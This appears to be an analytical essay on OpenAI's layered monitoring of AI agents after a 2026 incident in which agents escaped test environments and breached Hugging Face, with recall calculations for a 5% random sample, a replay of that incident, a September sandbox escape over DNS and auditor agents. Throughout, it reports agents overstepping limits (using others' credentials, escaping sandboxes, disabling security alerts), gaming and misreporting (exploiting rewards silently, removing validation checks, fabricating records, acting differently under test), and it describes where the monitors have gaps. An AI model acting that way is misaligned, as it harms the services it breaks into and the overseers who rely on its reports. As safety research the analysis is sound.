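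GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the agents in the attack, and about 5% of those agents ran on the same model, which is a likely source of shared blind spots. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the model lied to them, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have noticed. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors in the analysis.

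People still made the most important decisions. Responders judged the June alert, staff at the two companies compared credentials on July 20, and the investigators noticed that the first set of transcripts was incomplete. But in each case, machines had already narrowed down the material, and people never read a random sample of all the agents' activity.

### The wider look-back review

By July 28, OpenAI had found that agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. The August report added older cases, including one that became public three months after it happened. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research project had used exposed credentials to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

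Reuters reports that the review has since reached far more organisations. OpenAI has informed over 100 of them about unauthorised activity tied to its agents and is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI describes some of the cases as models using internet access in unintended ways, or running without the restrictions that would, in retrospect, have been ideal, so the figure doesn't mean 100 break-ins.

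The full cost is not public, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that their small part of it came to about $400,000 of computing, supplied free by OpenAI, or roughly $300 for each transcript they examined. At that price, nobody could study 50 petabytes in the same depth, so the review has to rely on cheaper automated searches to decide which records to examine closely, much as U.S. Bank's look-back did.

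OpenAI is therefore applying a new filter to activity that the old monitors either checked without flagging or never checked. The filter can find many cases, especially in activity that was never monitored. But it is best at finding cases that resemble known ones, because OpenAI used the Hugging Face attack to improve its monitors. It is less likely to find agents that misbehaved in other ways or left no trace in the stored records.

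The review was still under way at the time of the Reuters report, and OpenAI had warned that it would take months. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe case identified so far. It is still examining why its staff did not respond sooner to the warnings in May and June.

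## OpenAI's random sample of unflagged agent activity

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to tests and training runs it had not been watching. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes the enlarged system, in which people review activity only after four automated layers. The first layer passes most activity as harmless, but a random 5% of what it passes goes to the second layer anyway. An AI model checks that sample, so people still see only what a machine flags.

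### From probes to people

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that scan a model's internal computations for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the false alarms, because later layers can dismiss those. OpenAI added the 5% sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour the company does not intend.

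Layer 1 is an AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, it looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.

If Layer 1 flags something, a Layer 2 agent investigates. It can read the suspected agent's whole history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. Some Layer 2 agents look for security incidents that need someone to intervene, while others look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

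Layer 3 covers sensitive work such as training, tests and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. For other work, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

Two kinds of work skip Layer 0: employees' use of Codex, and frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful results. Layer 1 reads all of this activity, so the 5% sample doesn't apply to it. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would send most of this activity to Layer 1 anyway.

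Layer 1 checks these two workloads at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free memory. An agent on a long task could run for some time between checks, and OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

The workloads also differ in when an alert can reach a person:

| Activity | First check | When alerts reach people |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Layer 1 reads everything | At any hour |
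| Employees' use of Codex | Layer 1 reads everything | OpenAI has switched paging off |
| Other monitored internal work, including tests | Probes, plus 5% of what they pass | Working hours only |
| Customers' use of the most capable models | An adapted version of the system | No routine alerts to OpenAI staff |

False alarms explain most of the limits in the last column. OpenAI acknowledges that they prevent it from paging people about every workload around the clock. A working week covers about 40 of 168 hours, so if incidents start at random times, roughly three-quarters of the alerts on tests would come when they can't page anyone. An alert that waits until Monday lowers h1 in the recall formula if the damage happens on Saturday. Some critical alerts already pause the affected work automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity whenever nobody dismisses a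 critical alert within 30 minutes.

In customer deployments, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. It monitors requests that use tools through OpenAI's Responses API, but not through its Chat Completions API. It also has less context when OpenAI has promised not to keep a customer's data.

### How much a 5% sample catches

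Suppose the probes flag 90% of the sessions in which an agent misbehaves. The random sample sends 5% of the rest to Layer 1, raising the share that reaches it from 90% to 90.5%. If the probes flag only half, the share rises from 50% to 52.5%. If they never flag a particular kind of misbehaviour, the share for that kind rises from zero to 5%.

The sample also gives Layer 1 more to read. Suppose 100 of the million sessions the probes screen involve misbehaviour, and the probes flag 100,000 sessions, including 90 of those 100. The sample then adds 45,000 sessions to Layer 1's reading, an increase of 45%. On average it contains half a missed case, and there is a 60% chance that it contains none.

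If Layer 1 recognises 90% of the misbehaviour it reads and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, it will pass on 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms from the sessions the probes flagged, so about 45% of its flags there will be correct. From the sample, it will pass on an average of 0.45 real cases and 45 false alarms, so about 1% of its flags will be correct. Layer 2 can easily handle 45 false alarms, but people could not have read all 45,000 sampled sessions.

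The sample does much better with failures that recur. If the same failure happens k times and each occurrence has an independent 5% chance of selection, the probability that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

The chance that the sample includes at least one occurrence is 51% for 14 occurrences and 95% for 59. On average, the first occurrence to be sampled is the twentieth. The sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover repeated bad behavior, but it is poorly suited to stopping a single disastrous act.

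About 700 agents joined the July attack. If the probes had missed all of them and the system selected each agent's activity separately, a 5% sample would have sent about 35 to Layer 1, and the chance of selecting none would have been negligible. If the system selected whole test runs instead, there would have been a 5% chance of selecting all 700 agents and a 95% chance of selecting none. OpenAI describes the sample as 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, which does not specify the unit of selection.

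Layer 1 also has to recognise the failure when it reads it. If it does so with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.05d)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one detection falls:

| Times the failure occurs | Layer 1 always recognises it | Half the time | One time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 51% | 30% | 7% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

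The last two columns assume that Layer 1 errs independently each time. It may instead recognise half of all failures because it always recognises some kinds and never others. The first column then applies to the kinds it recognises, and the chance of detecting the others is zero, however often they occur.

The sample can also be used to estimate how many cases the probes miss, as the lawyers' samples of discarded documents were. Each missed case found in a 5% sample represents about 20 in the unflagged activity. If none is found, there are probably fewer than 59, because with 59 the chance of sampling none would be below 5%. In the example, the probes flagged 90 cases, so their recall could still be as low as 61% even if the sample contained no misses. These figures again depend on Layer 1. If it recognises only half of the sampled misses, each one found represents about 40. If it recognises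 none, the estimate will be zero whatever the true number.

OpenAI could also use the sample to improve the probes. Unlike the banks' verdicts on alerts, the sample covers activity that the probes did not flag. However, probes trained on it would learn Layer 1's mistakes too.

### A second machine reads the sample

People see a case that the probes missed only if it enters the sample and Layers 1 and 2, plus Layer 3 where it applies, all flag it. If each of these three layers flags 90% of the real cases it receives, people see about 3.6% of what the probes missed. The sample then raises the share of all cases that people see from 65.6% to 66.0%. In the recall formula, s is still zero for human reviewers, because they read nothing that the machines have cleared.

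Those numbers assume that the layers err independently. If all the layers instead miss the same 10% of cases, people see the other 90%, because everything the probes flag reaches them. But the sample adds nothing, since Layer 1 recognises none of the missed cases it reads. The system's records would look excellent, and finding no misses in the sample would seem to confirm them.

The probes read an agent's internal activity and Layer 1 mostly reads text, which should reduce the overlap. Layer 1 may catch a plain statement of intent that the probes passed. The probes are less able to make up for Layer 1's misses, because Layer 1 still has to confirm a probe's flag, and it may find nothing to support the flag if the agent wrote nothing incriminating.

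OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their reward without mentioning it in their reasoning, and it reports that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning, d in the table above falls for every session in the sample at once.

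In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI attributes part of that advantage to instructions it had optimised for Sol. It has not published numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate what the 5% sample is likely to find.

### The replay and the September alert

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. The October post also lists red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors, and audits of current internal traffic. Of these methods, the audits are best suited to finding ordinary misses, if they examine unflagged activity and the auditor does not tend to miss the same things as the monitors.

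The main published result is a replay of the July incident. When OpenAI ran its current monitors on the recorded behaviour, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said it believes responders would have had time to interrupt the activity well before the models reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

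This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. Like the replay OpenAI reported in August, it shows only that the monitors can now detect a known failure early.

The agents were taking a test, and alerts on tests page staff only during working hours, so whether anyone would have acted on the alert depends partly on the day it arrived. OpenAI dates the start of the breach to Saturday, July 11, so a warning more than 30 hours earlier would have arrived by Friday. If the same events had happened two days later, the alert would probably have come at the weekend, and the breach could have begun before staff returned on Monday. An automatic pause would have avoided that delay.

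The September alert is better evidence because it was raised in real time. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1.

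The September case occurred under the most favourable conditions the design allows. Frontier training runs skip the probes, so Layer 1 reads everything, and its alerts can wake a responder at any hour. The case therefore did not test the probes or the 5% sample, and one success can't show how many similar escapes the monitors missed.

### When random audits deter

A random check can be useful even if it rarely finds anything, because those who expect it may behave better. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study this in an October 2026 working paper, which Market Business News summarises. In their economic model, a company sets an AI agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can stay within its authority or take an unauthorised action, and it can spend effort hiding the evidence.

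Rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model under certain conditions:

- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't learn before it acts whether the company will audit it.
- The company can build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective.

A simplified calculation shows why all three matter. Suppose an unauthorised action gains an agent one point, and the agent receives a penalty if an audit uncovers it. With a 5% chance of an audit, the expected loss exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than 20 points. If the agent can destroy the evidence half the time, the penalty has to exceed 40. If it can always destroy the evidence, no penalty is large enough. And if it knows in advance which actions the company will audit, it can limit its misbehaviour to the others.

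In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations, but they also give agents that still break the rules a stronger reason to hide what they did. The detection rate among these agents can fall as a result. A company that audited more and found less could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

OpenAI's sample meets the second condition if selection is random and agents can't see or influence it. Whether it meets the first is harder to judge. Network logs that agents can't alter should remain reliable even if an agent hides its activity, but Layer 3 checks them only after Layers 1 and 2 have flagged a case. Layer 1 may therefore clear a sampled session with a clean transcript and suspicious network traffic before anything compares the two.

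OpenAI deliberately does not apply the third condition during training. When a training example sets off a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training, because a model that loses reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. Gans and Holden's result about concealment points to the same danger. Since detection by the monitors carries no direct penalty in training, there is little reason to expect the 5% sample to deter misconduct there, and its value lies in what OpenAI learns from it.

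Gans and Holden also consider a task with no legitimate solution. If an agent earns credit only for completing the task, an unauthorised attempt can be more attractive than stopping, because the agent can only lose a reward it would not have earned anyway. Giving credit for recognising that a task can't be completed safely makes stopping more attractive. This fits the July tests, in which many agents with apparently impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The argument is still theoretical. Gans and Holden don't test these measures in a working company, and real agents may not weigh gains and penalties as they do in the model.

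*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the July incident with a method for studying large groups in which each member responds to what the group does. In the paper's account, the agents believed that someone would scrutinise their transcripts, but the risk of detection never materialised. Although the model leaves out learning, the paper argues that agents who had watched others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of that risk, so deterrence weakens unless detection sometimes happens and agents can see it. Silently sending sampled sessions to another model would not make detection visible to agents, but pausing a run might.

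The paper puts more weight on making the target impossible to reach, because that works whatever the agents believe about detection. OpenAI now aims to train its frontier models with no live internet access. This is difficult to ensure, since in its September incident the model escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no such access, and a monitor had to catch it.

### Auditing agents as a separate search

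In a December 3, 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI wrote that "Monitors may miss misbehavior". It said its measurements from real use depend on the work models happen to do and the failures its monitors can detect. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next.

OpenAI's monitoring of internal work has still uncovered failures that few people would have thought to test for. A user told one agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this instruction to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. Such a failure is especially awkward for a monitoring system because it can stop a correct flag from reaching anyone.

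OpenAI therefore also searches for misbehaviour before it appears in real use. It gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. An auditor changes the task or the environment, observes how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing validation checks that blocked them, and trying to get outside their isolated environment to recover lost data. One model fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

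This resembles the game in which Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find a classifier's errors, except that software replaces the players. An auditor that placed someone else's credentials in the environment may have an advantage over Layer 1, because it doesn't have to infer from a transcript that the model had no right to use them.

OpenAI can also estimate recall directly by testing whether its safeguards would detect the failures that auditors find. If auditors produced 50 failures and the monitors flagged 45, the monitors' recall on those failures would be 90%, with a plausible range of about 78% to 97%. This estimate is tighter than the one from the 5% sample in the earlier example, and it needs far fewer readings. But it covers only the kinds of failure that the auditors provoked. Auditors also choose where to look, so their results can't be used to estimate how often such failures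 happen in real work, as a random sample can.

The auditors are also AI systems, and may not think of the things that the monitors fail to recognise. Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. In a recent study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although OpenAI had expected models to behave better under test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately measure the rate of misbehaviour.

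Users' reactions provide another way to find failures without relying on the monitors' flags. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models study users' responses to detect when a model has done something wrong and identify what it did. Because the method uses real interactions, it can reveal problems that no tester imagined. But it has the same weakness as the employee complaints that OpenAI compared with its March monitor, because people react only to failures they notice.

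### Sampling at other companies and by outsiders

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also developed systems that start with probes that need little compute and send suspicious cases to a language model. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both systems look for misuse by customers. Anthropic's examines requests and answers together for signs of work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while Google DeepMind's examines only requests and concentrates on hacking. Neither addresses misbehaviour by the model itself, or the possibility that a model could learn in training to avoid setting off the probes.

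No published account appears to describe either company sending a random share of unflagged activity to the second stage, or having people read such a sample. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, which corresponds to r in the recall formula. It has not reported how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person, which would be needed to estimate h1.

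People could learn about common failures from even a small sample. Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. If they also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged ones each week, they would read 2,600 unflagged transcripts in a year. If they found no misbehaviour in any of them, the 3/n rule would put the elusion rate below about one in 870. That would rule out widespread misbehaviour of any kind the readers could recognise. There could still be more than a thousand missed cases in every million transcripts, so the human sample couldn't replace the much larger one that a machine can read. It would, however, add a human check on activity that all the machines had passed.

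Outside evaluators have done little random sampling so far. METR and Redwood Research tested the version of OpenAI's monitoring that preceded the expansion and found several ways for agents' activity to escape review. Wijk and colleagues came closest to random sampling when they sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board, but they did this after the attack was already known.
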